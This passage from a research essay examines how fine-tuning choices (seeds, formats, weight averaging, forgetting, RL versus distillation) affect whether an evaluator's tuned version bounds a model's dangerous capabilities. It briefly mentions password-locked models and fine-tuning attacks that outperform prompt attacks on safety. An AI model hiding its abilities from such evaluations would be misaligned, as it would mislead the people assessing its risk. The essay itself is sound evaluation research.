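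On new problems of the kind used in tuning, the median model scored 0.89. On the mixed problems, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The tuning seed mattered much less than the pre-training seed. When Yang and Park tuned seven of the base models 14 times each, most scored at roughly the same level each time, and only borderline ones varied much.

This result partly favours Premise 2, because the premise concerns a single base model, whose pre-training seed is fixed before anyone tunes it. But the result limits what a developer can infer after pre-training again with the same recipe, since a low score for one run doesn't carry over to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that success at some tasks splits into two groups across seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies such splits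 in Pythia, a family of open models with several pre-training runs at each size.

But a small spread between tuning seeds doesn't show that the model has reached its ceiling. Yang and Park took two base models that had done badly and trained them further on ordinary pre-training text, while pulling their internal signals towards those of a base model that had done well. They then tuned both models on the angle task with the same pull. Scores on mixed problems rose from the lowest level to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the weak models to copy the strong one's outputs on the same text had no such effect.

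The researchers repeated the main step in Pythia-160M, using questions that require combining two facts about invented people. The weakest of ten base models scored 0.222 after ordinary tuning and 0.403 when they pulled its signals towards those of a stronger model. Every run with this method scored higher than every control run, in which they held the model's signals close to their starting values. An evaluator who repeated ordinary tuning many times could have found a stable score of about 0.22 and concluded that this was the model's limit.

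The models are very small, and the method needs the weights of a stronger model from another pre-training run, which outsiders rarely have for a frontier model. Even so, the experiment shows why an evaluator shouldn't estimate the spread between other people's results by changing only the seed, since other people can also change the method.

### Chess in two formats

Anyone can change the format of the fine-tuning data. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), an essay from a training programme for safety researchers, tests whether other reasonable formats would give models of about the same quality. That they would is the unstated fourth step of the evaluation argument described earlier.

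The author used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5, and drew positions from three sets of games:

- about 6,000 games between people on the website Lichess, with at least 30 minutes for each player
- about 500 games between versions of the chess program Stockfish at five levels of strength
- about 300 games that GPT-3.5 models had played.

The model was asked for the next move at a random point after the opening in each game. The main measure was how often its move was illegal. A second measure, regret, was how much worse its move left the position, by Stockfish's estimate, than Stockfish's own move would have. Regret is less informative here because, to compare formats fairly, it was calculated only on positions where no format had led to an illegal move, which excluded many of the hardest positions.

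The formats fell into two families, though a chess player would hardly notice the difference between them. In the block family, the model received the whole game so far as a single line of standard notation. In the move-by-move family, the game was a conversation in which the user's messages gave one side's moves and the model's messages gave the other's.

Before tuning, small changes in wording mattered. Among prompts that nearly always produced a correctly formatted chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time and the worst a little over 25 per cent. Repeating the instruction at the end of the message helped a lot, but adding examples of correctly written moves made the results much worse. Telling the model that it was playing White made little difference, even though it was playing Black half the time.

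The author then tuned the model separately on each format, using the best of several candidate moves as training examples. Tuning largely removed the effect of wording differences within the block family. Five versions tuned on block prompts usually chose the same move, which suggests they had learned nearly the same way of playing. Tuning did not remove the difference between the families. The move-by-move versions still made clearly more illegal moves and had somewhat worse regret. They also agreed with the tuned block versions less often than the untuned model did when given a block prompt.

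The premise therefore held within one family of formats but not across the two families. An evaluator who tried five wordings of the block prompt would have seen the results converge, and could reasonably have taken this as evidence of an upper limit. Someone who started with the conversational format, an obvious choice for a chat model, would have underestimated what the same weights could do after different tuning.

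GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation, made illegal moves about 0.1 per cent of the time as White and 0.25 per cent as Black, with no tuning by the author. None of the tuned chat versions played legally that consistently, though the best prompts gave similar regret. The names of the instruct and chat models suggest that they come from the same base model, but the experiment doesn't establish this. If they do, the result is direct evidence that one tuned version can score well below another even after more fine-tuning.

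Later tests also suggest that prompt format affects performance. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that a blogger used prompting to get GPT-4o, a newer chat model, to play chess almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The changes that helped most were including three examples and making the model repeat all the earlier moves in its answer before choosing one. Examples had hurt GPT-3.5, so an evaluator can't assume that a format that works for one model will work for another.

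### Objections to the chess result

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One reader, who had worked on the password-locked models, thought the author might not have tuned enough. In those experiments, a wrong learning rate or too few passes through the data had made fine-tuning much weaker. He asked how many examples the author had used, whether the author had searched for good settings, and whether each result came from a single run. OpenAI's tuning service may also train only a small adapter, which could be too weak for the model to learn an unfamiliar format.

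He also doubted that chess was typical. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on an enormous number of games in exactly the block notation, so any other format might be a handicap that has no equivalent in most tasks. He thought the essay's original title was too broad and suggested the narrower one it has now. Another reader agreed, and argued that small changes in set-up can greatly affect any fine-tuning and that determined tuning may still get more out of a model than equally determined prompting.

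These are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-3.5 could never have learned to play well in the move-by-move format, but they support premise 2 less. If the author's tuning was too weak, the scores didn't show it, and an evaluator could make the same mistake with a dangerous task. The premise requires the evaluator's version to be near the ceiling, and a version held back by a poor learning rate leaves other people as much room for improvement as one held back by a poor format. The objection about chess is stronger. For exploits or laboratory protocols, there may be no single notation that dominates the pre-training data as standard notation does for chess, so the gap between formats could be smaller. Nobody has run the same comparison on a dangerous task with a current model, so the size of that gap is unknown.

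### Four ways to label a tweet

The same author later tested a simpler case with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that could already tell whether a text was positive or negative. The tuning data were 256 tweets. The prompt asked the model only to "evaluate" the text, so the model had to work out from the labels that the task was about sentiment. The author tuned three models on each of four sets of labels.

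| Label for positive / negative | New tweets in English | Prompt and tweets in French | Instruction to give the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | Learned | Carried over | Sometimes carried over |
| Positive / Negative | Learned | Carried over | Sometimes carried over |
| 0 / 1 | Learned | Carried over | Never carried over |
| Horizontal / Vertical | Learned | Carried over | Never carried over |

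All four sets of labels contain the same information, and all four kinds of model would have done well on a test of new English tweets. They behaved differently only when the instruction changed in a way that was absent from the tuning data. The models with natural labels could sometimes follow the new instruction, perhaps because tuning had linked the task to a representation of sentiment they already had. The others may have learned a narrower rule that happened to fit the tuning data.

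This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. As the author acknowledged, the task is easy, the answers are single words and the data are unusually uniform. An attempt to get a similar result on a harder task, simulating simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules, had so far been disappointing. The author had also hoped to overturn a past evaluation by finding a format that drew out much more ability than the evaluators had, but admitted failing. That failure slightly supports premise 2. But it was one person's effort over five months, mostly through OpenAI's tuning service, and the 3/*n* rule gives no useful bound when *n* is 1.

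### Small changes that spread

A developer might hope that light tuning leaves dangerous abilities alone. If a customer trains a model on a few hundred polite emails and the weights barely move, the old test results should still apply. A theorem by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, shows that a small movement of the weights doesn't guarantee this. They call an unplanned change in a model's other answers spillover, and prove that, under certain conditions,

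*average squared change on other inputs ≥ c · γ² · average squared change on the tuning examples*

where *c* depends on how smooth and well-behaved the model is near its starting weights. The overlap *γ* measures how strongly the other inputs respond to movements of the weights in the directions that the tuning examples use. More exactly, *γ*² is a lower limit on the average squared response to a movement of length one in any of those directions.

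In the two-weight model, for example, tuning on (1, 1) from (0, 0) raises both weights by 2 and changes the answer for (1, 1) by 4. It changes the answer for (1, 0) by 2, because that input depends on only one of the weights. The answer for (1, −1) doesn't change, because the two movements cancel. If all the other inputs were like (1, −1), the overlap would be zero and we could conclude nothing from the theorem. In a large model, most sets of inputs probably share some directions with the tuning data, though how many would have to be measured.

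The proof assumes that there are far fewer tuning examples than weights, and that training stays in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move so little that the model's outputs change almost linearly with them. It also assumes a squared-error loss, whereas developers usually train language models with a loss based on the probability of the correct token. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, because *γ* reflects the direction with the least overlap. The researchers' experiments used artificial data and networks no larger than a single attention layer with a small network on top. Penalising movement of the weights reduced that movement, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was large. They say nobody has yet confirmed the explanation in real language models.

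The theorem implies that light tuning on something harmless is not enough reason to keep using a tested version's old score. Because it concerns the squared change, it doesn't show whether the score goes up or down. Tuning on a customer's emails could make a model slightly better or slightly worse at writing exploits, and the bound would be the same. The theorem also gives only a minimum amount of change, while a safety margin needs a maximum, so a developer would have to run the test again.

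### Tuned past the best point

Even on the task that someone tuned for, the tuned version may not be the best one within reach. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three base models to follow instructions using a dataset called Dolly. They then took a weighted average of the tuned weights and the original ones:

*θ = (1 − τ) θ_base + τ θ_tuned*

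where *τ* is between 0 and 1. They measured the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The regularised versions had a penalty on large weights during tuning.

| MT-Bench score | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Regularised fine-tuning | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Regularised, then averaged with the base model | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

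Averaging improved all three models on the very skill they had been tuned for. Hao and colleagues call the problem it corrects overadaptation: the tuned model has fitted accidental features of the tuning data and lost useful knowledge from pre-training. A calculation with a single weight shows why a mixture can beat both of its parts. Suppose the base model's weight is off by a fixed amount *b*, and the tuned model's weight is right on average but has random error with variance *v*. The expected squared error of the mixture is

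*(1 − τ)² b² + τ² v*

which is lowest when *τ* = *b*² / (*b*² + *v*). If *b*² and *v* are equal, the best mixture is half and half, and its error is half that of either model. Hao and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with more weights than examples.

The gains from averaging are only 0.12 to 0.29 points on a ten-point scale, and with 80 questions and an AI grader, some of that could be noise. But averaging needs no further training, so anyone who has both sets of weights can try twenty values of *τ* in an afternoon and keep the best. A developer who tuned a model for a dangerous task and tested only the final weights would have missed these versions. For open-weight models, attackers would have the base weights too, so an evaluator should include such mixtures in the search.

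### Few effective directions

The strongest reason to expect tuned versions to be alike is that fine-tuning seems to need only a small part of a model's freedom. Researchers test this by fixing a random set of directions in the space of weights and letting training move only along them:

*θ = θ₀ + Pz*

Here *θ₀* is the base model's weights, the columns of *P* are the chosen directions, and *z* is a short list of numbers that training adjusts. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews early work in which fine-tuning often succeeded with surprisingly few directions, the success of low-rank adapters on many tasks, and a 2026 experiment in which adjusting just 13 numbers taught a model mathematical reasoning. With 13 numbers and thousands of examples, there are enough data to determine a solution. Counting the model's billions of weights would then exaggerate how much its tuned versions can differ.

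However, two tuning runs can each be limited to a few directions without sharing the same ones. In the two-weight model, suppose tuning from (0, 0) may change only one weight. The only solution for the example (1, 1) is then (4, 0) if the first weight moves, or (0, 4) if the second does, and these two solutions give different outputs for (1, 0). *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) notes that, for real adapters, knowing that fine-tuning is low-dimensional isn't enough to tell which dimensions matter for behaviour. *Neural Thickets* gives some reason to expect variety, since its main claim is that the neighbourhood of a pre-trained model is dense with versions that are good at different tasks.

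It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within a few directions when nothing forces it to. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the changes were low-dimensional in early layers but more spread out in deeper ones. In a model tuned on school mathematics, half of the internal features that switched on or off in one early layer were unrelated to mathematics. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) warns against using weight statistics alone to judge how deep alignment training goes. The same caution should apply to conclusions about capability.

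Low dimensionality makes premise 2 believable when people tune on the same task, in similar formats and with competent settings. The five block-format chess models and the repeated runs on LLaMA2 and Qwen3 fit this description. If such runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 1,000 should be only about 1.6 points above the average, which a developer can easily allow for. The premise is much weaker when people use different formats or methods. In the Pythia experiment, changing the method made a difference of 18 points, which the evaluator could not have discovered by running more seeds.

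An evaluator can make premise 2 safer to rely on by tuning on the dangerous task itself, in several formats that look as different as possible, and using the highest score rather than the average. If the evaluator skips this search and has only a low score from a version tuned for conversation, premise 2 has very little support.

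## How well scores carry over between tuned versions

A developer may not need premise 2 in full. Two tuned versions with different ceilings can still show capability transfer, meaning that across a set of base models, one version's score accurately predicts the other's. If transfer were strong enough, a developer could test the version it has and calculate what a more dangerous one would score.

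The evidence for transfer is usually a correlation across several base models, because one base model with two tuned versions gives only one pair of scores. But correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. In the invented example below, a developer has tested the chat versions of five base models, someone else has tuned each base model for the dangerous task, and a score of 50 per cent or more counts as dangerous.

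| Base model | Chat version (%) | Version tuned for the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 22 |
| B | 10 | 31 |
| C | 15 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 49 |
| E | 25 | 58 |

Every score in the right column is 13 plus 1.8 times the score in the left, so the two columns rank the models identically and have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet model E's chat version scores halfway to the threshold, while its other version scores above the threshold.

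A developer who knew the 13 and the 1.8 could have predicted the 58. The correlation doesn't supply those numbers, so somebody would have to tune earlier models for the dangerous task and measure them. The developer would then have to assume that the same line holds for a new model, which is often more capable than all the models used to fit it. Real correlations are also below 1. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores being predicted and *r* is the correlation, the typical error of a prediction is

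*s √(1 − r²)*

In the example, *s* is 14.2 points. With the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would be 6.2 points. If errors are normally distributed, a model with a predicted score of 45 would then have about a 21 per cent chance of scoring above 50.

In practice, too, measures can rank models similarly but give them different scores. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares automated judges that label models' answers safe or unsafe. The judges ranked checkpoints almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but disagreed about what share of the answers was unsafe. Agreement on rankings is not enough for a bound, which requires one result to be consistently at least as high as the other. Che and colleagues found a relation close to this: fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on nearly every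 model they tried.

### Ranking models after the same preparation

Some models are better prepared for a test than others because they have seen similar material in training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed much of this difference by tuning each model on a benchmark's training examples before testing it on that benchmark. They describe the result as a measure of a model's potential rather than its out-of-the-box performance.

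They used 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion weights, and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each model and benchmark, they trained adapters for five passes through the data at three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. This gave 1,464 tuned versions. They then checked how far each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, using Kendall's tau:

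*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

where *C* is the number of pairs of models that the two benchmarks put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Without the tuning, the average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of pairs. With it, the average was 0.76, or agreement on 88 per cent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The rankings also provide more direct evidence about premise 2, because the 61 models include many base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows roughly where some of these pairs rank on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions.

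| Model | Base, untuned | Instruction-tuned, untuned | Base, after the same tuning | Instruction-tuned, after the same tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 54 | 14 | 15 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 51 | 60 | 16 | 29 |

After an evaluator tuned both versions in each pair for the task, four of the six pairs ranked next to each other, as premise 2 would predict. Before that tuning, the instruction-tuned Qwen1.5-7B ranked second from last, below models a small fraction of its size, so its score was very weak evidence of what another version could do. The two versions of Gemma-7B stayed far apart even after the same training. Perhaps the earlier instruction tuning did some damage that one more round of light tuning couldn't repair.

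Zhang and colleagues found that a single number for each model accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores after tuning, up from 70 per cent before. This number tends to be higher for models pre-trained with more compute. If the pattern extended to dangerous tasks, a developer could tune a model on harmless tasks and estimate roughly how it would compare with other models on dangerous ones. But none of the 24 benchmarks covers cyberattacks or laboratory work, and a model could still be unusually strong at one task, since 14 per cent of the variation is unexplained. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks because of tuning problems, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The dropped benchmarks may be the ones that most resemble a hard test of dangerous capabilities.

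Even a perfect ranking would not limit how high any model could score. If every model became 20 points better at writing exploits next year, the ranking would stay the same. A ranking can support a relative claim, such as that a new open-weight model has less potential than one already public. But with an average tau of 0.76, about one pair of models in eight changes order between benchmarks, and the models a developer wants to compare are likely to be close together.

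The study gives evaluators a reason to test the base model as well as the chat version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Among base models, perplexity rankings before tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 among instruction-tuned models.

### From one stage of training to the next

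Developers often choose between pre-training recipes by testing the base models, assuming that the better base model will also be better after tuning. Fan and colleagues tested this assumption. Across their nine mixtures of pre-training data, the correlation between accuracy on a benchmark before and after supervised fine-tuning averaged about 0.5 for models with 240 million weights and 0.6 for those with a billion.

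Scores on science and common-sense questions carried over best, with average correlations above 0.5 at both sizes. Scores carried over poorly on tests of fine distinctions in meaning. The correlation was below 0.3 at both sizes on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and on MultiRC, a reading test. In the smaller models, the correlation was negative on WinoGrande (−0.31), which asks what a pronoun refers to, and on MNLI (−0.34), which asks whether one sentence follows from another. This means that mixtures that scored higher on these two benchmarks before tuning tended to score lower afterwards.

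A correlation of 0.6 is not much help for predicting a score. By the formula above, it makes the typical error only a fifth smaller than guessing the average every time. With nine mixtures, the correlation is also very uncertain. For a single benchmark with a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

Fan and colleagues also found that a mixture that improved scores on one common-sense benchmark often lowered them on others in the same category. This is a problem for proxy tasks, because scores on them have to rise and fall with scores on the dangerous task. Results from small models also did not always hold for larger ones. Text filtered for educational value raised scores on sentence-inference tests by 5.0 points at 240 million weights but lowered them by 4.4 at a billion. The study covered neither code nor safety. Its nine mixtures are nine different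 base models, so it shows how pre-training differences survive one kind of tuning. It did not test whether scores on one tuned version of a base model predict scores on another.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) follows models from supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning. The version trained on varied examples scored about 5 per cent lower than the version trained on repeated ones after supervised fine-tuning, but about 6 per cent higher after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested both only after the first stage would have expected the wrong one to end up more capable. High scores at that stage could come from simple or uniform examples, which teach a model quickly but prepare it less well for later training.

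More pre-training doesn't guarantee a better tuned version. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model OLMo-1B did over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. The paper attributes this to longer pre-training making the weights more sensitive to any later change. Someone with earlier checkpoints from the same run might therefore get a better tuned version from one of them than from the final weights.

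### Abilities lost in tuning

One reason a tuned version's score only weakly predicts the scores of other versions is forgetting, where training on new material makes a model worse at something it could do before. If the tested version has forgotten part of a dangerous skill and other versions haven't, its score underestimates what they can do.

Average scores can hide this. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before tuning and 80 afterwards. It may have kept the same 80, or lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted changes question by question. They also subtracted the losses that lucky guesses would produce. If a model with accuracy *a* before tuning and *b* after it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, then on questions with *k* options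 the expected share of losses due to luck is

*(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)*

With four options and an accuracy of 80 per cent both times, this is 1.3 per cent, so nearly all of the 15 losses would be real.

This way of counting also shows a gap in the definition of *M*, which covers only one version at a time. Someone with both versions in the example can use whichever one works for each question, and so answer 95, although neither version scores above 80.

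Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and less than earlier research had suggested. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting in culture and general knowledge, while the models improved at mathematics. Some models tuned for a narrow purpose forgot the most. OpenCodeReasoner, a family of models tuned for programming, forgot a lot in every category, but part of the measured loss occurred because the models answered with a number instead of the required letter when a question's options were numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the test failed to elicit.

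*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses in seven models of up to 80 billion weights tuned on legal or medical data. Their developers had already instruction-tuned all seven. A second round on 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field, lowered the Gemma models' scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3 per cent of their earlier value, mainly because of losses in mathematics and code. The Llama models lost 8.2 per cent in reasoning, 16.6 per cent in multi-turn conversation and up to 29.4 per cent on tests in other languages. The loss in multi-turn conversation could matter for cyber tests, in which a model must keep track of a long series of actions.

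Tuning an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data lowered its multilingual score by 16.4 per cent but raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a common test of general knowledge, by 0.4 per cent. MMLU-Pro alone would not have revealed the loss. The Portuguese example used earlier to explain premise 2 was a hypothetical case of the same kind.

Some of the losses were reversible. When Thede and colleagues followed instruction tuning with direct preference optimisation, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. Mathematics partly recovered, and code recovered less consistently. An evaluator who tested the models between the two stages would have underestimated what they could do after one more ordinary stage of training.

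Harmon and colleagues usually saw less forgetting in larger models, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. Neither study included a frontier model, so a developer would have to measure forgetting in its own versions, most obviously by running the same test on the base model and several checkpoints. Mixing weights is a less dependable remedy than Hao and colleagues' results suggested. In two of Harmon and colleagues' three models, adding even a little of the original checkpoint made performance worse.

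### When a damaged model gets a safety score

Tuning can also damage a model so badly that its safety scores become meaningless. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tuned four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets. They tried four adapter settings for each and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They could check answers automatically on four of the datasets, so they knew how well each version had learned its task. They then gave the versions 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and had Llama Guard, an automated judge, label the answers safe or unsafe. They measured coherence by using another language model to calculate how improbable the text was.

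The strangest results came from models tuned on ARC, a set of school science questions where the correct output is a single letter.

| Version | Correct on ARC (%) | Answers to harmful prompts judged unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, original | 78.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B, tuned on ARC | 86.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, original | 86.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, tuned on ARC | 91.0 | 35.8 |

When the researchers read the tuned models' answers, they found that many were incoherent, often just one character. Llama Guard had labelled many of these unsafe, so the models seem much more dangerous partly because a lack of capability was counted as a lack of safety. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns of the same error and recommends a second judge that checks whether an answer carries out the harmful request.

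Vishnubhotla and colleagues think "safe" would be the better label for these single-letter answers. That describes the answers fairly, because a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. But a judge that labelled them safe would give the damaged model an excellent score, and a developer could mistake the damage for caution. Similarly, the model would score close to zero on a capability test with written answers, whatever it knew. Neither score would be evidence about a version that can still write sentences. The researchers recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, or rewriting the safety prompts in the format the model was tuned on.

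Safety results were also inconsistent when the answers were coherent. After tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one collection of harmful prompts and less safe on another. For the smallest model, a second judge that scored compliance instead of harm sometimes showed the opposite trend from Llama Guard.

The researchers also tried SafeLoRA, a method that modifies a trained adapter to preserve the original model's safety behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on school mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced the share of answers judged unsafe from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy on the mathematics fell from 68.5 to 49.7 per cent. On the other three checkable tasks, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 6.3 points, and for Qwen-3-4B the safest version was better at mathematics than the ordinary one. A developer who had tested only the safest Llama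 version would have underestimated the mathematics accuracy achievable with ordinary tuning on the same data by about 19 points.

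## Whether fine-tuning reveals ability or adds it

When tuning removes an ability from a version, that version scores lower than other versions of the same model. Premise 3, which concerns gains, holds that tuning within a given budget adds little new ability, so later versions won't do much that the base model couldn't already do in some form.

The usual argument that fine-tuning reveals ability is that a base model learns from trillions of tokens and fine-tuning adds only a tiny fraction of that, so tuning probably brings out abilities that pre-training put there. If tuning never did anything else, developers could set an upper limit on what every tuned version can do by testing the base model thoroughly. Tuning could raise the chance of solving a task from 1 to 90 per cent, but the base model would also solve that task given enough attempts. Its pass@*k*, the share of tasks it solves at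 least once in *k* attempts, would then be an upper bound on *M* for a large enough *k*.

It is hard to know how many attempts are enough to show that a base model lacks an ability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, then, tuning never makes an impossible answer possible, and any claim about new ability has to specify a number of attempts. A base model that succeeds once in a million attempts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. If tuning raises that rate to nine in ten, it has added an ability for any practical purpose.

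### Base models with many attempts

Most of the dispute is about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others. The programming and visual reasoning tests started with models that were already instruction-tuned.

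The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it is likely to solve over many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the chance of solving problem A in one attempt from 10 to 90 per cent but lowers the chance for problem B from 1 to 0.01 per cent. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, both the base model and the trained model almost certainly solve A, but the chance of solving B falls from 92 per cent to under 3 per cent.

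In a longer experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt (%) | New problems, 256 attempts (%) | Training problems, 1 attempt (%) | Training problems, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
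| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

The lists of solved problems also suggest that fine-tuning mostly reveals ability the model already had. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

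With hundreds of attempts, a model might get a mathematical answer right by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these hardest problems in one set of school problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of reasoning was sound. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

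Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is bounded by it, but their results are slightly mixed. Of the six training algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts, and all six beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are more consistent with training adding little ability than with it adding none.

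Even if the cap holds, it may be too loose to be useful. The base model scored 69.1 per cent with 256 attempts, about 40 points above the best trained model's single-attempt score. If a single-attempt score of 50 per cent counted as dangerous, a developer relying on the cap would have to treat the model as dangerous, even though none of these versions came close to that score.

The cap also doesn't cover distillation, training a model on answers from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. This version scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tried. The best-known evidence that tuning only surfaces old ability therefore applies to only one kind of tuning.

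### Does longer training go further?

The main reply, "ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models", argues that the pattern appears in specialised fields where the starting model was already well trained, and that longer training can substantially extend what a model solves in other fields. The experiments started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, itself a tuned version, and used several techniques to stop its answers from becoming too uniform during a long run.

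Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, later checked its models question by question. They gave the models 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics, which partly supports the original argument.

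Results varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96 per cent of problems in one attempt and the starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40 per cent to 30. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown, so training had added ability there for anyone limited to that many attempts.

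Standard benchmarks leave little room for fine-tuning to show new ability, because base models already solve nearly every problem in them when given enough attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore collected 181 school-level problems that at least one of the open models they tested had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then gave each tuned version 1,024 attempts at the problems its own starting model had failed.

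| Tuned version | Kind of tuning | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
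| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

The smallest gains may be partly luck. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,024, it has a 37 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. The starting model would probably have solved some of the 115 problems in another 1,024 attempts. Luck can hardly explain the distilled models' gains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the two groups had different starting models and training, so the table doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone. But it shows that tuned versions can do far more than a base model does in 1,024 attempts.

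### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@*k* can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. A single success suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include another success. Further training on that problem therefore can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

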